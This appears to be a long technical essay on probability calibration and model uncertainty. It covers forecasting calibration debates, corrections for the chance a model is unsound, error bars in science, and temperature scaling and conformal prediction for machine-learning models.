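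Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting method fails not just on one sequence but on uncountably many, which is more than even an endless numbered list could hold. There are also uncountably many sequences on which all computable methods (those a computer could run) fail. Dawid replied that these sequences are still negligible in a sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns them a total probability of zero.

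*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) recounts this exchange and answers Dawid with a different, topological notion of size. Its proof uses a game in which two players write an endless weather record, taking turns to add as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants it to be miscalibrated.

Suppose the first player adds 1,000 days with an average error of zero, both for forecasts below 50% and for the rest. The second player then adds 1,000 days under the snow rule. At least one of the two groups must now have at least as many new days as old ones, so its average error is at least 25 points. The first player can correct this, but the second can undo the correction on every turn, so the error never settles at zero.

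Topologists call a set of sequences *meagre* if the second player can always keep the finished record out of it, and they call whatever holds outside such a set "typical". In this sense, failure is typical for every forecasting method, and all computable methods fail together on a typical sequence. Belot concludes that something is wrong with the idea that rationality consists in having coherent probabilities and updating them on the evidence, because it would require rational people to be certain of succeeding at a task even though success is rare among the possibilities.

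But "typical" does not mean "probable". *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, makes this point against a related argument in Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches 50% with probability one. Yet the sequences where this happens form a meagre set, because the second player could always add enough heads to push the share to 90%. In a typical sequence, the share of heads keeps swinging back to nearly 0% and nearly 100%. Anyone who treated typical events as probable would have to be sure that frequencies never settle down, which is a stranger conviction than the one Belot criticises.

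This reply shows that we can't infer from Belot's result how likely a forecaster is to fail, but the forecaster's certainty still isn't evidence that it is calibrated. The coin's share of heads approaches 50% with probability one only if the coin is fair, just as the forecaster's errors cancel only if its probabilities are right.

Elga answers *Bayesian Orgulity* in another way, by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities. Without that rule, a coherent person can doubt that their opinions will ever converge on the truth. Cisewski and colleagues dispute Elga's example. They agree that others like it exist, but find such beliefs unreasonable. Giving up the rule makes little practical difference to calibration, because the bound of 1/(4n) covers a finite number of days and doesn't need the rule. Even a coherent person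 who rejects it must give at least a 99% chance that their average error over the next 10,000 days will be below 5 points.

Belot grants that practical statisticians need not worry about this, because calibration over an infinite future is remote from practical questions. Schervish went further and, in a passage quoted in the statistics forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, questioned whether calibration has any role in learning from data. But calibration over a few hundred or a few thousand cases matters in practice, and the ten days of snow show that a coherent forecaster can be miscalibrated over a finite run too.

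### Forecasts drawn at random

The snow rule works only if the adversary knows the forecast before choosing the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who draws each forecast at random can get as close to calibration as desired on any sequence of weather. The adversary may know all past weather and forecasts, the forecaster's method, and the odds of each possible forecast, but it must choose the weather before learning which forecast was drawn (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*).

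Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a procedure simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. For each figure c, it keeps track of a gap:

G(c) = snowy days among those with forecast c − c × number of days with forecast c

If some figure has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring figures, the lower with a positive gap (it snowed more often than forecast) and the higher with a negative one (it snowed less often). Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0% can only be wrong by being too low and a forecast of 100% only by being too high. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with odds that make the average gap zero.

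Suppose the forecaster has announced 40% on 20 days, 11 of them snowy, and 50% on another 20, 9 of them snowy. The gaps between actual and predicted snowy days are 11 − 8 = +3 and 9 − 10 = −1. It therefore draws 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Depending on the draw, snow would widen the first gap to 3.6 or narrow the second to −0.5, and a dry day would narrow the first to 2.6 or widen the second to −1.5. The adversary must choose the weather without knowing which gap it will change, so neither choice reliably makes the record worse. A slight variant of this method keeps the long-run calibration error to about half the distance between neighbouring figures, or 5 points here. A finer scale makes the error smaller.

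The procedure uses no barometer, satellite picture or theory of the weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it balances past errors and doesn't predict anything. Foster and Vohra (2011) conclude in *Calibration* that a calibration test can't tell a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather from one who knows the true probabilities. They also report a broader result by Sandroni. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some ignorant forecaster can almost always pass it too.

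These results still leave ways to detect knowledge. To pass some simple tests, an ignorant forecaster would have to do calculations that no known method can do in a reasonable time. Comparing two forecasters on the same days also reveals more than testing one alone. The random forecaster's guarantee covers only the calibration part of the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) locates expertise in the rest of the score, which depends on how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

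Foster and Hart's earlier paper also shows that the forecaster doesn't need random draws if the test pools nearby forecasts smoothly. In the snow example, the forecasts for snowy days climb towards 50%. Pooling them with the forecasts of exactly 50% makes them look well calibrated, because it snows on half of all days. But a driver who fitted snow chains only when the forecast reached 50% would still be wrong every day.

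The random forecaster's guarantee depends on the outcomes, because it needs them to compute the gaps. Dawid recommends that a coherent forecaster use outcomes too, by treating its own probabilities as tentatively as doctors would treat a statistical diagnosis program. Doctors would use the program while it seemed to work, and change or drop it if its predictions conflicted with what happened to patients. The forecaster could decide in advance which results would count against it, such as 80 out of 100 temperatures falling above its midpoints, and revise its beliefs if they occur.

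Kadane objected that no finite record can settle what happens in the infinite long run, and that a coherent forecaster has already decided how to respond to every possible record. Dawid accepts that revising probabilities because of a poor record is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts, but he sees no alternative. A perfectly consistent forecaster can store all the evidence of its miscalibration, but it can't doubt its probabilities because of that evidence without becoming inconsistent. Testing its calibration requires comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes.

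## How far can the chance that the whole model is wrong move a displayed figure?

When a medical program calculates that a patient has a 1% risk of a disease, the figure holds only if the program's model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific estimates of catastrophes, but their formula works for any calculated probability. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the figure is sound, then

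P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The program calculates only P(X | A), the risk of disease if its model is sound. P(not A), the model uncertainty, is the chance that the model is wrong, and P(X | not A), the *fallback*, is the risk of disease in that case. Both have to come from outside the model. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, similarly distinguishes the probability that an argument yields from the confidence that remains after allowing for flaws in the argument.

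### Three displayed figures

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the medical model is unsound, perhaps because this hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, and that the patient's risk would then be 30%. The 1% on the screen should be

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

The table adds a second patient, whose displayed risk is one in a million, and a 70% rain forecast with a fallback of 50%.

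| Displayed figure | Fallback | Corrected figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 2.45% | +1.45 points |
| 0.0001% | 30% | 1.50% | +1.50 points |
| 70% | 50% | 69% | −1 point |

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the change:

corrected − displayed = P(not A) × (fallback − displayed)

A 5% chance that the whole model is wrong can move a displayed figure by at most 5 percentage points. A one-point change in the chance of rain makes no difference to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. But adding 1.5 points to a one-in-a-million risk multiplies it by about 15,000, which could turn a risk that a doctor would ignore into one that justifies a test.

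The corrected risk also cannot fall below 1.5%, the product of the 5% and the 30%, so it stays at about 1.5% whether the screen shows one in a million or one in a trillion. High confidence is limited in the same way. Suppose a chatbot shows 99.99% confidence, but there is a 5% chance that the method behind this figure is unsound and the answer is no better than a coin toss. The corrected confidence is about 97.5%, so the chance of a wrong answer rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40.

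These results depend heavily on the fallback. A fallback of 30% might suit a clinic where many patients have the disease. If the fallback were instead the general population's risk, say 1 in 10,000, the one-in-a-million figure would rise only to about six in a million. If developers have adjusted a figure to match real outcomes, it already reflects the model's failures in those cases, so the 5% assigned to P(not A) should cover only failures that those cases could not reveal.

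### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C). They assume that slips in calculation are independent of the rest, which gives

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat, leaving out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

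Simple mistakes are common even when lives depend on the result. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospitals that imply errors in 1–2% of drug doses. For risk estimates, they think it is reasonable to assume a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. With 30 such calculations, the chance of at least one mistake is about 3%.

A theory or model counts as sound if it is adequate, even if it isn't exactly true. Adequate means that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the task requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for predicting the path of an asteroid but not the behavior of electrons in an atom. P(not A) can therefore differ between two uses of the same model. For example, the ovarian cancer models of Barreñada and colleagues were more adequate for ranking a group of patients than for estimating one patient's risk.

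### The collider estimates

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter", which could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. An influential paper used this argument to estimate that the risk was below two in a billion per year.

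The paper needed about 30 steps to reach that number. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the estimated risk. The safety argument did contain a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our own survival is weak evidence, because a destroyed planet would have no observers. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than before. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the fallback matters as much as P(not A).

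For the Large Hadron Collider, the main fear was black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they were stable, those from a collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were not only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do.
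- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of the three arguments had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 8,000. But they share some of their physics, so the true chance is probably higher. Networks trained on the same data share errors in a similar way.

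Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That could be correct as P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. For the overall risk to be that low, P(not A), the chance that the argument is wrong, times the fallback probability of disaster in that case would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰. No experience with scientific arguments could justify such a number.

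Ord and colleagues instead asked how small that product would have to be. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the product could be at most

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

With a P(not A) of 1 in 10,000, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument establishing this and called for more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report. They did not show that the collider was dangerous, because they had no estimate of the fallback either. Someone with good reasons to think that disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the report were flawed could accept their formula and still switch the collider on.

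They argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

### Averaging over rival models

A developer who doubts a model could combine it with others. *Model averaging* weights each model's prediction by the model's probability given the data D:

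P(X | D) = Σ P(X | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D)

Model averaging works well if a good model is on the list. But the weights always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the list has two models, one that puts the chance of rain at 10% and one that puts it at 30%. After 100 days with 50 rainy ones, the data favour the 30% model by more than a billion billion to one. The average is then about 30%, and the weights suggest near-certainty that the 30% model is right, although both models are badly wrong.

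The developer could add an entry for "none of these", but it would need its own starting weight and prediction, which are P(not A) and the fallback again. In *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison*, Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner (2023) try to prevent overconfident weights by simulating data from the listed models and fitting "meta-models" to the resulting weights. This shows how much the weights can vary by chance, but the simulated data come from the listed models, so they can't represent a world that none of those models describes.

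### Adding a term for the discrepancy

Another approach keeps a single model and adds a term for its distance from reality. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the true outcome for an input x as

y(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x)

where f is the model, θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and δ is the *discrepancy*.

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what this term can do with a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model assumes y = βx, and the true value of β is 0.65. Because of friction, the real machine produces somewhat less:

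y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

Without a discrepancy term, 11 observations with efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an estimate for β of 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate was 0.571 and the standard deviation 0.012. The true value was three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so the extra data mainly reduced the stated uncertainty around a wrong value.

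Adding the discrepancy term, δ, made predictions within the range of the data accurate, and more data improved them further. But it didn't recover β, because any value of β fits perfectly with a suitable δ. At an effort of 2, the machine does 1.18 units of work. A β of 0.65 with a δ of −0.12 fits this as well as a β of 0.5 with a δ of +0.18.

The choice starts to matter outside the data. The usual discrepancy term returns to zero far from any observation, so the prediction there depends only on β. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, while a straight line with a slope of 0.57 predicts 11.4.

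Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the true value only after they added realistic information about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort increases. That information comes from knowing how friction works, not from the straight-line model or the measurements. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) finds that all methods of this kind need assumptions about the form of the discrepancy to estimate parameters accurately.

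Newer methods can extrapolate better when their assumptions suit the problem. In a simulated example from *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026), two methods fitted the data well, but one stayed closer to the truth outside the data range. A user who saw only the fits could not have known which method to trust there.

Sometimes modellers have neither a second model to average with nor an outcome to compare with. *Overcoming structural uncertainty in computer models* (2014) describes this as usual in health economics, where models predict the costs and benefits of treatments. The statisticians Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley therefore split such a model into smaller steps, ask experts how far each step might be from reality, and calculate how much each possible error would affect the final result. This shows which parts of the model most need improvement, but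 the sizes of the errors are still expert judgements, and Strong and Oakley recommend generously wide ranges.

### Models about models

*Model Uncertainty First, Not Afterwards* (Glad and Hjort, 2016) recommends building extra uncertainty into a model from the start and estimating its size from the data. This is better than picking an allowance afterwards, but someone still has to choose the form of the extra uncertainty, and its size can be estimated only for errors that show up in the data.

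Engineers face the same limit when they compare a fast simulation with a slower, more detailed one. In a method Smyl reviews, they run both on many inputs and add the typical difference to the fast simulation's uncertainty. The result accounts for the difference between the two simulations but not for the detailed simulation's own errors.

Ord and colleagues state the general problem in a footnote. An argument can allow for errors in its parts, but to allow fully for its own failure it would need a further argument at a higher level. The same is true of a screen that shows the corrected 2.45% risk. That figure comes from a larger model, which assumes a 5% chance of failure and a 30% fallback. If the larger model also has a 5% chance of being unsound, with the same fallback, the risk becomes 3.83%. After n such layers it is

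30% − 29% × 0.95ⁿ

Ten layers of doubt raise the figure from 1% to 12.6%, and with enough layers the original 1% no longer matters. If the doubt instead halves with each layer, the figure settles at about 3.8%. An endless series of doubts can therefore have a limited effect, but we can't determine from any layer how quickly the later doubts should shrink.

In practice, the first correction may matter far more than later ones. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. If P(not A) and the fallback are both 1 in 1,000, the risk rises a thousandfold, to about one in a million. They then suppose that their own reasoning has a 90% chance of being wrong, and that the report's figure should stand if it is. Even such serious doubt about the correction lowers the new estimate only tenfold, to one in ten million.

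### How often published error bars fail

Physicists have published error bars for more than a century, and later measurements show how often those bars were too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published in 1986) describe Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. It was off by three standard deviations because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. For another quantity in particle physics, six measurements agreed reasonably well until 1973, but later, more accurate ones differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

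Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from an old one. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation, this would happen 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that the actual share was between about 10% and 40%. Measurements of the speed of light shifted by much more than their error bars. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reports that a dip in the measured values in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that light was changing speed.

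Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the check with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the disagreement is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

For example, 10.0 ± 0.3 and 12.5 ± 0.4 differ by five times their combined uncertainty, so z is 5. If the uncertainties were correct and normally distributed, z would exceed 5 in about 0.00006% of pairs. It exceeded 5 in 7.8% of pairs in a separate set of physical constants, 2.0% in medical research, and 12% in comparisons between laboratories. If the errors in each pair were independent, and every z above 5 meant that at least one of the two measurements had failed, about 4% of the measurements of constants would have failed.

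Better practice can reduce such failures. Large disagreements were much rarer when six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards, such as lengths and masses. But some causes are hard to foresee. At one particle collider, electric current leaking from a nearby railway disturbed the magnetic field for years before anyone noticed. These numbers come from measurements, so they don't give a failure rate for AI models, but they show that experts can check their work carefully and still leave out much of the uncertainty.

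In a more extreme case, from finance, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Under a standard model that treated daily changes as normally distributed, this was a fall of about 20 standard deviations, with a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. Suppose an investor had allowed a 5% chance that the model was wrong, and thought that in that case such a crash might come once in 25,000 trading days, or about once a century. The probability would then have been two in a million per day. After the crash, the same assumptions would have made it practically certain that the model was wrong.

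The model had the wrong shape, with too little probability far from the average, so widening its ranges would not have fixed it. Multiplying the standard deviation by seven would have put the crash within three standard deviations, but it would also have made the range for an ordinary day far too wide. Bailey finds the same fault in the normal distribution as a description of scientific errors.

### Is the 5% made up?

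Someone has to choose P(not A), since showing the model's figure uncorrected amounts to choosing zero. A critic could fairly say that an invented 5% makes the corrected figure no better than the original. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection, that nobody has objective probabilities for the risk of disaster from AI, by pointing out that engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on for the space shuttle *Challenger* either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because they have nothing better.

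The choice can also be based on the track record of similar models and arguments. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious flaws are never retracted, so this range is closer to a lower bound on P(not A).

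The statistics of past errors can also be used to correct the width of a range, which Shlyakhter (1994) proposed as a hedge against unsuspected errors. In the version Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe, the true standard deviation is an uncertain multiple of the reported one, and a field's past errors determine how large that multiple tends to be. Under a normal distribution, about 5% of outcomes fall more than two standard deviations from the forecast. The correction raises this share to about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use.

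For a single model, *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* suggests a simpler estimate. After K big surprises in N cases, the chance that the next case brings another is about K/N, if the surprises are unrelated. Three failures among 60 comparable models would give 5%. If none of the 60 had failed, the record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.9% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million comparable models without a failure. Track records can therefore support a P(not A) of a few per cent, but hardly ever one small enough to justify a displayed risk of one in a billion.

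Someone also has to decide which models are comparable, and a new kind of AI system may have few predecessors. The fallback is even harder to set, because it requires knowing how often the event happened when such models failed. Beauchemin and Staley (2026) argue in *Uncertainty* that an inquiry into uncertainty can be worthwhile without ending in a number. Here, it might at least identify the assumption most likely to fail.

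Rough bounds are often enough to decide whether the correction matters. Suppose P(not A) is between 1% and 10%, and the fallback is between 5% and 30%. The displayed 1% risk could then become anything from 1.04% to 3.9%, so the correction might be negligible or nearly quadruple the risk. The one-in-a-million risk would become 0.05% to 3%, at least 500 times the displayed figure.

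## What can checks from outside establish, and where do they stop?

Developers often have cases whose outcomes they already know, and they can use these to measure how far a model's confidence is off, provided the cases are held-out data that the model did not see in training. With enough of them, a developer can correct the confidence figure, and can even guarantee how often a list of possible answers will include the correct one, however wrong the model is. But the guarantee holds only on average, over cases similar to those already checked, and someone has to find out the outcomes of those cases first.

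### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair adjusts a single number. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, and *temperature scaling* first divides every score by the same number T:

P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the scores by a T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Suppose a program chooses between two diagnoses. On the held-out cases its two scores always differ by 2.2, so it shows 90% confidence, but it is right only 75% of the time. With T = 2 the difference becomes 1.1, and the program shows 75%. For a new case with a difference of 4.4, it shows 90% instead of 99%. The program still picks the same diagnosis, because dividing by T doesn't change which score is higher. Real score differences vary from case to case, so developers choose the T that makes the known answers most probable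 overall.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tried this on image and text classifiers. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, adjusting a single number cut the expected calibration error from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the error to 25.5 points because it fitted quirks of the held-out cases. The success of the single-number correction suggests that the network was overconfident in a fairly uniform way. Guo and colleagues trace the overconfidence to training, where a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their networks, the late stage of training cut the share of wrong answers on new pictures from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

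Temperature scaling uses the same T for every case, so it can't correct opposite errors on different subjects. If a model is overconfident about drug doses and underconfident about geography, one T can make its confidence right on average but still wrong on both subjects.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting the probabilities, a developer can use held-out cases to work out how long a list of answers needs to be. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version of *conformal prediction*. With a target of 90% and 99 held-out cases, it works like this:

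1. Give each held-out case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, list every answer whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. In the earlier 1904 Olympics example, Model A gave St. Louis 60%, Chicago 30% and Paris 10%, so its list would be St. Louis and Chicago. If Model B had the same cut-off and gave Chicago 93%, its list would contain only Chicago, the wrong answer. The method permits such misses in up to one case in ten.

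The guarantee is

P(the true answer is on the list) ≥ 90%

provided that the new case is *exchangeable* with the 99 old ones, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The proof takes only a few lines. Rank the scores of the true answers in all 100 cases. If only chance decided which case came last, the new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its true answer is on the list whenever its rank is 90 or lower, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. This is also why the cut-off is the 90th score and not the 89th, although 90% of 99 is about 89. For n held-out cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Without ties, the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

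This proof does not assume that the model is accurate. A poor model makes the ranges wider or the lists longer, but the coverage stays the same. Take the earlier ensemble that predicts 7 when the true average is 10 and the noise variance is 1. For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error, and here 90% of the errors are below about 4.3. The conformal range is therefore 2.7 to 11.3, which contains the outcome 90% of the time. A perfect model would need a range less than half as wide, from 8.4 to 11.6. If the scores are pure noise, the lists contain random answers and are just long enough to include the true one at the required rate.

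A developer can also make the ranges wider for hard cases by dividing each error by the error that a second model predicted for that case. The guarantee holds even if the second model predicts poorly, because the held-out cases correct for its errors on average.

The 90% is itself an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have drawn. With one particular set, the long-run coverage can be higher or lower. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, it follows a known distribution:

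coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

With 99 cases, coverage is between about 83% and 95% for most sets. With 1,000 cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%, which they consider good enough for most purposes.

### Good coverage on average, bad coverage for some

Suppose the lists include the true answer for 95% of the patients in a large group that makes up 90% of the total, but for only 45% of the remaining patients. The overall coverage is

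0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

so the guarantee holds, although a patient in the small group would do slightly better to bet against the list. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25.

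Groups can also arise from how people use the lists. If 900 of 1,000 lists contain the right diagnosis, overall coverage is 90%. But if doctors act only on the 100 lists that name cancer and nothing else, and 30 of those are wrong, coverage is 70% for the lists they act on.

A developer who knows which groups matter can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each, but every group then needs enough held-out cases of its own. With a 90% target and only eight cases, the formula sets the cut-off at the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the list has to include every possible answer.

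Many groups are this small in practice. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses photographs of 1,081 plant species, where most of the threatened species have few pictures. A single cut-off gives short lists that often leave out rare species, while a separate cut-off for each species protects them all but makes the lists extremely long. As a compromise, Ding and colleagues divide the model's probability for each species by how common the species is. If the model gives a photo 60% for a species that makes up 10% of all pictures and 2% for one that makes up 0.1%, the ratios are 6 and 20, so the rarer species goes on the list first. The overall 90% guarantee still holds, but there is no guarantee for any individual species.

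Patients would prefer a guarantee for themselves to one for a group, but a method can't usefully provide one without assumptions about the data if their features vary continuously, as age and blood values do. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result by Vladimir Vovk, and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showing that if such a method promises 90% coverage for every combination of features, its ranges must be infinitely long on average for almost every patient. A patient's exact combination of features has almost certainly never occurred before, and without assumptions, the data can't exclude the possibility that outcomes for that combination are completely unlike those of similar patients. One method that keeps the promise shows "any value at all" to a random 90% of patients and an empty range to the rest, so its ranges give no information about any patient's outcome.

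Barber and colleagues' own theorem concerns a more modest guarantee, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 1% of patients, fell within one group of the minimum size, that group would still have 90% coverage. They proved that if the guarantee has to hold for every group that anyone could define, essentially no method can meet it with shorter ranges on average. With normally distributed errors, a 99% range is about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% range. Protecting groups as small as 1% of patients would require a 99.9% target, which makes the range about twice as wide as a 90% range and takes at least 999 held-out cases. The ranges grow faster when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

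A developer can get around these results in two ways. One is to promise coverage only for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, and Barber and colleagues give a method for this. The other is to assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which makes coverage for individuals approximately right as the data grow. That assumption about the world could be false, and this possibility is again a form of model uncertainty.

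### When the new cases differ from the old

Exchangeability can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the *quantization* (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), two settings that companies routinely adjust. They tested eight small language models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%. When the held-out cases and the new cases used the same settings, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

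For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the scores, which cuts Model A's probability for Paris from 10% to 2%. If the cut-off calculated at temperature 1 admits only answers above 5%, Paris falls off the list. The same happens to every true answer to which the model gives a low probability. In the experiments, the damage was greatest at low temperatures, but some mismatches did little harm on some models and question sets, and others made the coverage too high. A company can protect itself by calculating a cut-off for each setting it might use and applying the loosest one, but this makes the lists longer and doesn't help with untested settings.

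A correction to a model's confidence can also stop working when the inputs change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Networks with temperature scaling were well calibrated on the original photographs, but their calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. Ensembles were better calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. So disagreement among an ensemble's networks can still be useful when an outside correction no longer fits the inputs, though it misses errors that the networks share.

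Models often report high confidence on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Ovadia and colleagues gave networks trained to read handwritten digits images from a different dataset, and most of the methods they tested still gave high confidence. Valdenegro-Toro reports a similar test in which some pictures of clothing received very low uncertainty and some real digits received high uncertainty, so no threshold on the model's uncertainty would have separated the clothing from the digits.

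A developer who knows how the mix of cases has changed can correct for it. If a new hospital has twice the share of older patients, each older patient among the held-out cases should count for about twice as much. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this works only if patients with the same features have the same chances of each outcome in both places, and the developer knows accurately how the mix changed. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own guesses in place of true answers when the new place has not yet supplied any outcomes. On image tests, this recovered part of the lost coverage but produced longer lists. The guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the shift, which is hard to verify without outcomes.

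### Adapting as outcomes arrive

If every outcome becomes known soon after the prediction, the developer can drop the assumption of exchangeability altogether. The method of Gibbs and Candès adjusts the tolerated miss rate αₜ after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the miss rate settles at one in ten however the data change.

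Gibbs and Candès tested this on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Ranges with a fixed miss rate failed badly for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive ranges, the share of values that fell inside stayed about as close to 90% in every two-year period as chance would allow. The adaptive ranges also did well on the other stocks.

The formal guarantee is much looser than these results. After T cases, the share of misses is within

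(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

of the target, where α₁ is the starting value. With these settings that is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 cases, or about 72 years of trading days, to guarantee a share within one percentage point. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the original one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. After a long run of misses, αₜ can also fall below zero, and the range then includes every possible value. Like the forecaster that draws its forecasts at random, this method keeps its promise by balancing past errors, without any understanding of the stock market.

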